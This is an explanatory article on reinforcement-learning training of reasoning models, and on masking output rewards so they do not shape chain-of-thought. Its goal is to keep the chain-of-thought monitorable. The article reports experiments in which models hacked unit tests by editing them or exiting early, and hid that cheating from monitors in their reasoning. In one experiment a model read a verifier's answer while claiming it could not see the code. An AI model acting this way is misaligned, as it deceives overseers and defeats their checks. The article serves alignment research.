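# Restricting output-reward gradients to answer tokens in reasoning-model training

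## What does a reward on the answer actually train?

Restricting output-reward gradients to answer tokens is a technique for training reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Developers train these models largely by scoring the answer and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the standard procedure, the adjustment covers the whole response, including the reasoning, even when only the answer was scored. This technique confines some or all of the adjustment to the answer. It aims to keep the reasoning useful as evidence, so that someone who reads it can still tell if the model is about to cheat on a task.

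### The parts of a response and the reward

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A reasoning model's response starts with a chain of thought (CoT), the working that comes before the answer. The answer tokens are everything after the reasoning ends. They go to the user, or to the software environment if the model is working as an agent. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which DeepSeek R1, asked for a short poem about a goldfish, wrote several paragraphs about bowls, verbs for swimming and rhyme schemes before the poem. On harder problems the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. The boundary between reasoning and answer is often explicit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on training that model and its precursor R1-Zero, gives a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another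 around the answer, so a simple program can tell where the reasoning stops.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that matters here, requires a number for each response, called the reward. Whatever produces the reward is the grader. For qualities like clarity or helpfulness, developers use a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people (or another model) would prefer. When a program can check the answer, they can use a verifiable reward instead. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. A script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77 and returns 1 if they match, regardless of how the model reached its answer. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the function the model wrote on known inputs.

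An output reward is any reward that depends only on the answer. It can include both a task reward, for whether the model did the task, and an output penalty, for how the answer looks. For instance, a developer might give a point for passing the tests and subtract one if the answer mentions cheating.

### The policy gradient

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, developers mostly use policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). The model writes a response, the grader scores it, and the training code then makes each token of that response a little more likely if the score was good and a little less likely if it was bad. In symbols, for a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁ to y_T:

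$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here J is the model's average reward, θ is its weights, and π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability it gives to token y_t after the prompt and the tokens before it. Moving the weights along the gradient of the logarithm of this probability makes the token more likely. A_t is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. As Lambert explains, subtracting a suitable baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average but makes it much less noisy.

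The sum has a term for every token because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The reward for the response multiplies every term. Lambert also gives a version of the formula in which each token gets credit only for later rewards, since a token can only affect what comes after it. With a reward on the answer, both versions give every reasoning token the full reward, because the reward arrives at the end of the response, after all the reasoning.

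The true gradient of the expected reward on answers includes the terms for the reasoning tokens. The answers depend on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning is one way to raise that reward.

### One advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient method for reasoning models, gives every token in a response the same advantage. In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response gets a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

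DeepSeek's R1 training sampled 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a correct response has 3,000 reasoning tokens and 200 answer tokens, all 3,200 get +1.73, including those in false starts and in any wrong steps that did no harm. Reasoning tokens supply 15 of every 16 terms in that response's gradient sum, though the number of terms only roughly indicates how much each part changes the weights.

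GRPO also clips the update for tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither the clipping nor the penalty depends on whether a token belongs to the reasoning or the answer. In the training code that Lambert gives as typical, a completion mask multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if the model wrote it, whether in the reasoning or the answer, and by 0 if it belongs to the prompt.

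R1-Zero is the best example of a reward on the answer also training the reasoning. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with no human examples of reasoning, using one reward for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. No grader scored the content of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek wanted the reward to shape the reasoning in this way.

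Other methods spread the credit less evenly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come, so advantages differ from token to token. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores every reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward on the answer but gave more weight to tokens that influence the answer. It replaced each reasoning token in turn with a blank, measured how far the model's distribution over final answers shifted, and redistributed the advantage accordingly while keeping its total the same. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks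 from 51.3 with plain GRPO to 53.7. Weighting tokens at random gave 51.1, so the gain seems to come from giving credit to the right tokens.

All of these methods still train the reasoning on the answer's reward. Work on credit assignment mostly tries to direct that reward to the reasoning steps that led to it, and a developer who wants to keep the reward away from the reasoning has the opposite goal.

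### Training against a CoT monitor

The reason to want that is CoT monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or look at it more closely. The paper gives two reasons why this might work. On hard enough tasks, the model has to write its reasoning down, because the usual architecture can only carry out a long series of dependent steps by using the text it has already written. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write its reasoning down, but this is less dependable. The paper also acknowledges that a CoT is an incomplete record and that some misbehaviour will get past a monitor.

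In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested how useful such a monitor is and what happens when it becomes part of the reward. They first studied one of the company's most advanced models during training on coding tasks. The model had found two general ways to pass the unit tests without solving the problem, one of which was to exit the program before all the tests had run. A monitor built on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the CoT along with the actions and outputs, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs.

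They then trained a less advanced model that could edit the tests but was told not to. A response counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed some once the researchers undid its changes to them. When rewarded only for passing the tests, the model soon learned to cheat, and its CoT openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly every case. The researchers next changed the reward so that a response had to pass the tests and also not trigger this monitor.

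The model cheated less than before and produced more honest solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost nothing. In one example, the CoT discusses the logic of a counter at some length, and the edit that follows removes the test's check on that counter. This is CoT obfuscation, in which the behaviour continues but the reasoning no longer reveals it to a monitor. Baker and colleagues point out that the monitor missed hacks this simple only because it did not see the actions, and that a model may find complicated hacks much harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. The experiment is still worrying, because outside such a test there is often no independent measure of cheating, and a developer would see only that the monitor now flags almost nothing.

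OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, recommends against putting strong optimization pressure directly on the CoTs of frontier models. If users are to see the reasoning, a separate model can summarize it. Baker and colleagues accept that leaving the CoT alone may reduce performance or cost more money, which they call a monitorability tax. In 2026, after finding that graders had accidentally read the CoTs of several models, OpenAI repeated that it aims to avoid grading CoTs during reinforcement learning.

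### What the grader reads and what its reward updates

The obvious way to follow this advice is to hide the CoT from every grader. This controls what the grader reads, but not which tokens its reward updates. People easily confuse the two because "we don't train on the CoT" could mean either.

Two of the rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* update tokens they were not computed from. To judge helpfulness, DeepSeek gave the reward model only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. To judge harmlessness, it gave the reward model the whole response. It also added a reward for language consistency, the proportion of words in the CoT that are in the target language, because the model tended to mix Chinese and English. DeepSeek combined these into a single reward for each response, which GRPO turns into a single advantage for all of the response's tokens. The helpfulness reward therefore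 updates the reasoning as well as the summary, and the language reward updates the answer even though it is computed only from the CoT.

If the CoT is hidden from the grader, two responses with the same answer get the same output reward whatever their reasoning, so the model cannot gain by making the reasoning more pleasing to the grader, as it could in OpenAI's experiment. The reward can still affect the reasoning through the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare CoTs to a network's internal activations because training shapes both according to how well they lead to a highly rewarded answer, even though nobody supervises either directly. With a pure task reward, they write, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help the model get the answer right. An output penalty widens that pressure, since a rewarded answer must also look right. Korbak and colleagues count such indirect pressure among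 the things that could make CoTs less monitorable. So do Baker and colleagues, who suggest that training the answers to comply with usage policies might leak into the CoT because the same weights produce both.

To choose which tokens a reward trains, a developer has to change the training code, for example by adding another mask that separates the reasoning from the answer. This choice is independent of what the grader reads. In principle, a developer could even let a grader read the CoT and use its reward to train only the answer tokens.

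Suppose a model writes four responses to one coding task. All four edit the tests and pass, so each earns 1 point from the task reward. Two of them admit the edit in the answer, so they lose that point to an output penalty. The grader doesn't see the reasoning. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the two responses that admit the edit, the −1 applies to every reasoning token as well as to the admission.

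## How can a reward that never sees the reasoning change it?

The indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about could reach a CoT in several ways. When a developer trains answers to score well with a reward model, some of the pressure may reach the CoT through the weights it shares with the answer. They also described two slower routes. Human raters who can see the CoT may let it affect how they rate the answer, and a reward model trained on those ratings then carries the preference into later training, even if that training hides the CoT from every grader. And a developer who uses a CoT monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks will mostly fix the flaws that models wrote about, so over many training runs the remaining flaws will tend to be those that models exploit without saying so.

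Korbak and colleagues ran no experiments on this and listed how much indirect pressure a CoT can withstand as an open question. The same month, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) reported a first test in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, posted under these user names on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site. They penalized a model for what it wrote in its answers, hid the CoT from the grader, and found that the CoT changed anyway. They call this feedback spillover and describe their findings as early results from toy environments.

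### Penalizing a word in the answer

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in which a response's reward directly scales the update to every token. The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of text puzzles. In the first experiments, the reward for an answer was

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \min(a\,n,\; b)$$

The first part is the task reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second part is the output penalty, where n is the number of times a chosen word occurs in the answer, not counting the CoT, a is the penalty per occurrence, and b is the maximum penalty. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, an answer that uses the word three times loses 0.3, and one that uses it ten times loses 0.5.

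One of the puzzles, ACRE, describes objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and tells the model which of them activate a detector. The model must work out whether a new object would activate it, then give its answer with a brief explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in that answer. In one run the word disappeared from the CoT as well, while it stayed common in a run without the penalty. The researchers label their graph of these two runs as cherry-picked, but they also did many other runs to allow for chance variation, and the penalty clearly made the word rarer in the CoT in those too. A monitor would lose little, since it could follow the reasoning without the word "detector", but the result shows that a penalty on the answer can affect the CoT.

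The researchers then used a task that involved cheating. The model worked as an agent that could run terminal commands and see their output. Its folder held one file, verifier.py, a program that compares a proposed answer with a stored one. The puzzle was to find the size of the largest connected group of 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s. The researchers added a random nonzero number to the stored answer, so the correct answer always failed. If the largest group had 3 cells, the stored answer might be 8. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer or change the file.

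Here they penalized the phrase "ground truth", after the name of the variable that held the stored answer. The phrase almost vanished from the CoT, and the model did as well on the task as before. The authors count this as obfuscation, since the model kept reading the stored answer. But in the comments on the note, they explain that the model typically wrote "answer" instead of "ground truth", so a monitor might still catch the behavior if it followed the meaning rather than searching for the phrase.

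Tomek Korbak raised a related doubt in a comment on the note. The last layer of a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and training might lower the penalized word's score everywhere. The word would then disappear from the CoT even if the model were otherwise just as open about what it was doing. That shortcut wouldn't help against a penalty on a meaning that many words can express. The authors agreed that this possibility is a strong reason to be sceptical of the word penalties on their own, and said it was their main reason for trying a different kind of penalty.

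### Penalizing an admission

In the new version of the terminal task, a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the short explanation that the model gave with each command. The researchers removed the CoT and the command before the judge saw the response. The judge had to reply 0 if there was no doubt that the model was reading the verifier's code and doing no legitimate reasoning, and 1 if the model was not reading the code or the judge was unsure. The researchers computed a graded score from the judge's probabilities for its possible replies, then subtracted it from 1 and scaled the result to get the penalty, so clearer admissions received higher penalties. They scored the CoTs in the same way, but only for measurement.

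The pass rates in the table come from the authors, who added some of them in the comments on the note. The first two CoT scores are approximate figures that Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, cited in his comment. An episode is one full attempt at a task.

| Training on the terminal task | Pass rate | Penalty score for the CoT |
|---|---|---|
| No output penalty | 93.8% | about 0.32 |
| Judge penalty, 10,000 episodes | 82.6% | about 0.13 |
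| Judge penalty, one run of 40,000 episodes | 87% | 0.05 |

The model could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate also measures successful cheating. With the judge penalty, that rate fell by about an eighth, while the CoT score fell by about three fifths. In the longer training run, the pass rate was only 7% lower with the penalty than without it, while the CoT score was about 84% lower. So a drop in cheating can explain only a small part of the drop in the score. This fits the authors' examples, in which CoTs from early in training openly mention reading the verifier's code, and later ones work on the puzzle again without mentioning it. In most responses from the penalized runs, the model also claimed in its answer that it could not see the code, in the same turn that it read the code. The authors did not observe this without the penalty.

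The judge that scores the CoT is told to give a 0 only when the model is clearly doing no legitimate reasoning, so a CoT that mentions the file but also works on the puzzle may get a low penalty score. This may be why the score averaged only about 0.32 without the penalty, even though the model was cheating in nearly every episode. The best evidence that openness can be lost easily and almost completely is a single run, and there is no unpenalized run of the same length to compare it with.

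Shah listed several other reasons for caution. The cheating is easy and probably takes little or no reasoning. The researchers trained and measured the model on a single task, so it may have learned habits that apply only there. The task also rewards only cheating, whereas most real training tasks have an honest solution that a penalty could push the model towards. And because the judge had no access to the commands, it could penalize talk about the cheating but not the cheating itself. Shah said this is about as close as a reward can get to grading the reasoning without access to it.

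He also suggested two reassuring interpretations of the lower pass rate: rewards that cause obfuscation might make a model less competitive, or the penalty might have reduced the bad behaviour. The authors responded with the 40,000-episode run, in which the model passed more often than in the shorter runs while its CoT revealed less. This weakens both interpretations, but the authors were still reluctant to conclude much about competitiveness.

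Shah's last question was how hard the authors had to work to get the effect. The first phrases they tried were "detector" and "ground truth". They tried a few sets of instructions for the judge and reported the first with which the output penalty seemed to be converging. Another commenter spent two hours checking the judge's code line by line and found no errors, but did not get through all of it.

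### Two proposed causes

The authors propose two causes for the effect. Conditional spillover arises because the answer comes after the CoT and depends on it. If CoTs that avoid a topic tend to lead to answers that avoid it too, then penalizing that topic in the answer gives those CoTs a higher reward, and training reinforces them. Parametric spillover arises because the model uses the same weights to write the CoT and the answer. Training it to write safe-looking answers may generalize to everything it writes, including its CoTs. Both mechanisms would make the CoT mention the penalized content less. The authors later said they did not love these names, which make two mechanisms sound like two separate effects.

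A little algebra separates them. Let c be a CoT, o an answer and R(o) the output reward. Let Q(c) be the average reward of the answers that the model writes after c:

$$Q(c) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\, R(o)$$

The model's average reward on the prompt x is the sum of π_θ(c | x) Q(c) over all possible CoTs, and the product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c Q(c)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta Q(c)$$

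The first sum changes how likely the model is to write each CoT, based on how well the answers that follow it tend to score. The reward R is not computed from c, but Q depends on c whenever the answers do. This sum causes conditional spillover. The second sum improves what the model writes after a given CoT. But the same weights θ produce both the CoT and the answer, so a step that changes the answers can also change π_θ(c | x), a side effect called parametric spillover.

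For example, suppose a model cheats and passes every time, earning 1 point unless its answer admits the cheating. Answers admit it 60% of the time after CoTs that discuss the cheating openly and 10% of the time after CoTs that don't, so the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. If the model writes both kinds of CoT equally often, the overall average is 0.65, so the open CoTs have an average advantage of −0.25 and the silent ones +0.25. Each update makes the model a little less likely to discuss the cheating in its CoT. If instead 35% of answers admitted the cheating after either kind of CoT, both averages would be 0.65 and this effect would disappear.

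One commenter suggested that, for single words, the push exists because a language model is more likely to write a word it has already written. A model that must keep a word out of its answer therefore does best to keep it out of the CoT too. The authors replied that this is what they mean by conditional spillover. Some spillover remained in runs where separate models wrote the CoT and the answer, which they took as some evidence for this explanation.

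Parametric spillover should depend more on how sharply a model distinguishes its CoT from its answer. Another commenter argued that spillover should be strong if a model treats the two as one long response, and suspected that Qwen3-4B does this because it is so small. Korbak likewise expected less spillover in larger models and in models with more reasoning training. The authors had not yet tried any other model. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with models of different sizes, and also adding instructions that the model might lose reward for admissions in its answer but not for anything in its CoT. If these instructions weakened the spillover, that would suggest that the model had been treating the two parts alike.

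This objection is weaker against conditional spillover. A large model may represent exactly where its reasoning ends and still write franker answers after franker CoTs. As long as this is so, the first sum in the gradient will push its CoTs to be less frank.

### Training reinforces what came before the reward

Neither cause requires the model to plan anything. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that people tend to overestimate how intelligent reinforcement learning is, and that it is closer to evolution than to an intelligent process. A trained model's CoT can therefore include text that went along with high rewards at some point in training but no longer serves a purpose. Biddulph calls this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

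Much of the evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to reason about a loan application and then approve or reject it. The model earned most of its reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and the rest for using the right format. The reward didn't depend on what the reasoning said. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its CoTs never gave nationality as a reason. They mentioned it in 43.9% of responses, usually while summarizing the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

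Arditi and colleagues then tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they checked whether the untrained model was more often right or wrong when its CoT explicitly used the relevant attribute. Training tended to make explicit use more common if the untrained model was more often right in those cases, and less common if it was more often wrong. The changes were modest, and they warn that it is hard to define when a CoT "uses" an attribute.

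Biddulph illustrates the pattern with a rule that approves only applicants who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that mentions income will usually favour people with money to spare, which is wrong under this rule. CoTs that omit or downplay income get more reward, so training reinforces them, although no grader penalized mentioning income. Similarly, if CoTs that discuss cheating tend to come before answers that admit it, an output penalty can lower the reward for those CoTs, and training then makes them rarer.

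It is less clear that the loan model's CoTs are vestigial. At Biddulph's suggestion, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation without a CoT. It followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and in 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the model can mostly do without its CoT, and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But about half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. Without its CoT, the model lost between a third and just over half of its advantage over guessing.

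A second test also suggests that the CoT mattered. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose CoTs did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old CoT, and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so they mostly followed the CoT rather than the application. The CoTs influenced the recommendations through how they weighed the facts. For example, in two applications that differed only in nationality, the model treated the same $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a sign of financial strain for the American.

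One commenter replied that the model may have made its decision before it started the CoT, then copied that decision from the CoT into its answer because this was easier than looking back at one word in the application. Arditi agreed. When he let the model add to the old CoT before answering, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%, because the added reasoning sometimes led the model to a different recommendation.

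The gradient formula limits the vestigial argument. If the answers did not depend on the CoT at all, Q(c) would be the same for every CoT, and the updates in the first sum would cancel out on average. Chance could still reinforce useless text in a small sample, but training would reinforce it consistently only if the answers depended on the CoT at some stage. Text left over from that stage could remain after the model had learned to do without it, because nothing in the reward would remove it. A commenter expected a length penalty to eliminate most vestigial reasoning. Biddulph agreed that it probably would, but pointed out that the penalty would itself be a way of supervising the reasoning.

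### Leaving something out or encoding it

In experiments by lukemarks and colleagues, the CoT left something out. A commenter on their note distinguished this from steganography, in which a model encodes its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and the authors agreed that they had not shown steganography. Steganography would be a more serious problem for a monitor. A model that needs its CoT to work out how to do something harmful can't just omit the working, so it would probably have to encode it to evade a monitor. In the terminal task, omission was enough because the cheating took so little thought.

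The authors expected steganography to be hard to produce by training only on the answer. In the comments, they pointed to earlier work by Roger and by McCarthy and colleagues, who had difficulty producing it through reinforcement learning. A commenter who had worked with McCarthy and colleagues reported some success, but doubted that a penalty on the answer would have the same effect. The model has finished reasoning by the time it writes its answer, so it can drop the penalized words without needing a substitute.

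Another reason is that training can hardly reinforce a pattern that never appears, as Arditi and colleagues remark about explicit reasoning. A model will sometimes fail to mention its cheating by chance, and a reward can reinforce that omission, but the model is far less likely to hit on a working code by chance.

Some commenters disliked the word "obfuscation" because the model may not intend to hide anything and may only have learned that certain words go with a lower reward. That may well be right, but a monitor loses the same evidence either way.

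It is still unclear whether a penalty on the answer can also suppress reasoning that the model needs. Korbak and colleagues note that where CoT monitoring has worked so far, we don't know how much this depended on models needing to reason in writing and how much on their tendency to do so. In the research note's tasks, the models probably had only the tendency, which should be easier to train away. One commenter on the note proposed testing this with a harder version of the ACRE puzzle. One detector might respond to warm colours, another to soft objects and a third to round ones, while a final detector responds only when the first and at least one of the other two do. A model as small as Qwen3-4B probably couldn't solve this without writing down the steps. If it still reasoned openly about the detectors when penalized for naming them in its answer, that would support the view that necessary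 reasoning is hard to hide. If it began to encode the steps, that would show that the answer penalty can affect even reasoning the model needs.

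## How is the reward kept off the reasoning tokens?

Conditional spillover comes from the part of the gradient that makes each CoT more or less likely according to how well its answers score. A developer can stop an output penalty from causing this spillover by leaving the penalty out of that part, which takes only a few lines of training code. But many training methods also compute quantities from the whole reward or the whole response, and the penalty can still affect the reasoning through them.

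### The term to delete

Training code works with sampled responses, so the two sums in the gradient have to become averages over samples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write out the gradient that results when the reward depends only on the answer. With x for the prompt, c for the CoT and o for the answer, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

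The first logarithm covers the CoT tokens and the second covers the answer tokens. R(o) multiplies both.

Now suppose that the reward is the sum of a task reward and an output penalty, R(o) = R_task(o) + R_pen(o), where R_pen is zero or negative. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_\theta J = {} & \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{pen}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big]}_{\text{split masking deletes this term}} \\ & + \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{pen}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]\end{aligned}$$

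The term under the brace causes the penalty's conditional spillover. In the comments on their research note, lukemarks and colleagues proposed deleting this term and keeping the other three. With this change, called split masking, the task reward updates every token, while the output penalty updates only the answer tokens.

If one model wrote the CoT and another wrote the answer, split masking would train the first to raise the average task reward and the second to raise the average total reward. When a single model writes both, parametric spillover is still possible.

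### Full masking

Full masking removes both terms that train the CoT, so no output reward updates the CoT tokens. It is simpler to apply because the developer doesn't have to separate the penalty from the task reward, which is impossible for some rewards. But it removes the signal that teaches the model to reason.

Most of a response is usually reasoning, so full masking drops most of the terms in the gradient sum. For a model like R1-Zero, the reward would directly train only the answer written after the reasoning. On a mathematics problem, that leaves little to learn, since the answer mostly repeats the result of the reasoning.

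Full masking might also weaken the connection between the reasoning and the answer. Zhou and colleagues discuss a CoT that ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. They suspect that two earlier methods reinforce a mismatch between reasoning and answer by training the model to write 6 after this CoT. Full masking has a milder version of the same problem. If the model happened to write 6 after the faulty CoT, the update would make that answer more likely, and if it wrote 7, the update would make that answer less likely. The reward would not make the faulty CoT itself rarer in either case, as it does in standard training. A model trained this way could learn to disregard its own reasoning, which would reduce its accuracy and make the CoT less useful to a monitor that relies on it to predict what the model will do.

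### Four responses to one task

Suppose a model writes four responses to a coding task. The first, second and fourth pass the tests and earn 1 point each. The first and fourth lose a point for admitting in the answer that they edited the tests. The third fails the tests and admits nothing. The advantages below are rewards minus the group's mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

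| Response | Task reward | Output penalty | CoT advantage, standard | CoT advantage, split masking | Answer advantage, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: passes, admits | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: passes, silent | 1 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3: fails | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4: passes, admits | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In standard training, the total rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The update encourages only the CoT of the response that passed without admitting the edit. It discourages the CoTs of the two responses that passed and admitted the edit as much as the CoT of the one that failed.

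With split masking, the CoT advantages come from the task rewards alone, which have a mean of 0.75. The three CoTs that led to a pass each get +0.25, whether or not the answer admitted the edit, and the one that led to a failure gets −0.75. Full masking would give all four CoTs an advantage of 0. Masking doesn't change the answer advantages, so the model still learns not to admit the edit in its answers.

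If the second response also passed by editing the tests, split masking reinforces three CoTs that led to cheating. The mask can't correct a task reward that favors cheating, but it does remove the extra reward for reasoning that leads to cheating without an admission.

### The training code

The following pseudocode applies split masking to one prompt:

```
sample G responses and split each into a CoT and an answer
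for each response i:
    task[i] = task reward for the answer
    pen[i]  = output penalty for the answer      (zero or negative)

A_task = task - mean(task)
A_pen  = pen  - mean(pen)

for each token t that the model wrote in response i:
    if t belongs to the answer:  A[i,t] = A_task[i] + A_pen[i]
    if t belongs to the CoT:     A[i,t] = A_task[i]

loss = - average over all tokens of  A[i,t] * log_prob[i,t]
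```

Using A_task[i] + A_pen[i] for the CoT tokens as well gives standard training, and using 0 for them gives full masking.

As written, this is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline. For GRPO, the developer puts the same per-token advantages into the clipped objective. GRPO normally uses one advantage per response, but its formula also allows a different one for each token, and Li, Kang and colleagues used it this way to give more weight to influential tokens. PPO already has a separate advantage for each token, so the developer has to calculate the CoT tokens' advantages from the task reward and the answer tokens' advantages from the total reward.

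An explicit mask is needed to keep an output penalty off the CoT. Crediting each token only with later rewards doesn't do this, because the output comes after the CoT, but it can keep an early reward off later text. For example, *ADaPT* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a question needs reasoning. It places one reward on the token that opens the reasoning, adds a task reward for the whole response, and credits each token with the sum of future rewards. The reward for opening the reasoning therefore doesn't reach the tokens that follow.

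### Earlier methods that separate the two parts

Researchers have built training code that treats the reasoning and the answer differently, though for other reasons. The closest precedent is *Thinkquel* (Li, Attar and Dong, 2025), which trains a model to turn plain-language questions into database queries. The model first writes a short plan listing the tables and columns it will use, then writes the query. The training method, TS-GRPO, calculates two rewards for each response. The plan's reward depends on its format and on whether it lists the right tables and columns. The query's reward depends on whether the query runs, returns the right result, and uses the tables and columns in the plan. TS-GRPO computes a separate group-relative advantage from each reward, then uses masks to apply one to the plan tokens and the other to the query tokens.

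TS-GRPO therefore applies full masking to the query's reward. The researchers did this to stop the plan from getting credit for the query's success, not to protect the plan from optimization. They also scored the plan directly, which a developer who wants a monitorable CoT should avoid. To score how well the query follows the plan, the grader reads the plan, but the resulting reward updates only the query.

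On 500 test questions, Thinkquel's queries returned exactly the right result 61.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a version trained with GSPO, a method that uses one advantage for the whole response. On a second set of questions, Thinkquel scored 72.3% and the GSPO version 73.3%. So keeping the query's reward off the plan doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much. But the plan had its own reward, and TS-GRPO also changes how updates are clipped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks. The researchers also noticed that the query sometimes departed from the plan, even though they rewarded the model for following it.

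In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a thought about how good a response is and then score the response. They split the gradient into a term for the thought and a term for the score, updated the model on the scoring term, recalculated the rewards, and then updated it on the thought term. This doesn't keep the reward off the thoughts, which are still trained on how well the scores turn out, but it shows that a developer can handle the two terms separately.

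### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows what the mask does to the gradient. Its results are derived from the formula above, not from experiments.

The model always cheats successfully, so the task reward is the same for every response and has no effect on the gradient. The model writes a frank CoT, one that discusses the cheating, with probability p = 0.5, and otherwise a silent one. The answer mentions the cheating with probability 0.8 after a frank CoT and 0.2 after a silent one. A mention in the answer lowers the reward by 1 point. Each of the three probabilities has its own logit. The CoT logit a sets the probability of a frank CoT through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the other two logits set the probabilities of a mention in the same way.

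The average penalty reward is

$$J_{\text{pen}} = -\big(0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)\big) = -0.2 - 0.6\,p$$

The derivative of p with respect to a is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. Without a mask, the penalty's gradient on the CoT logit is therefore −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15, and training makes frank CoTs rarer. Split masking sets this gradient to 0.

The mask does not change the gradients on the two answer logits. Each is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, where 0.5 is the probability of the CoT that comes before the answer. Both answer logits can keep falling until the mentions have almost disappeared, while half of the CoTs remain frank. This result depends on the CoT and the answers having separate parameters. If they shared parameters, updates to the answers could also change the CoT.

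The mask slows the penalty's effect. For a small step along the gradient, the improvement in the average reward is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. That sum is 0.15² + 0.08² + 0.08² = 0.0353 without the mask and 0.0128 with it, so masked training initially removes mentions at 36% of the unmasked speed. Split masking rules out the fastest way to reduce mentions in the toy model, which is to make the CoTs silent.

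### Shared baselines and scales

The penalty can still reach the CoT if the code uses the total reward anywhere when calculating the CoT's advantages. This leak and the others below are also derived from the methods' formulas, and the derivations don't establish how large the leaks would be in a real training run.

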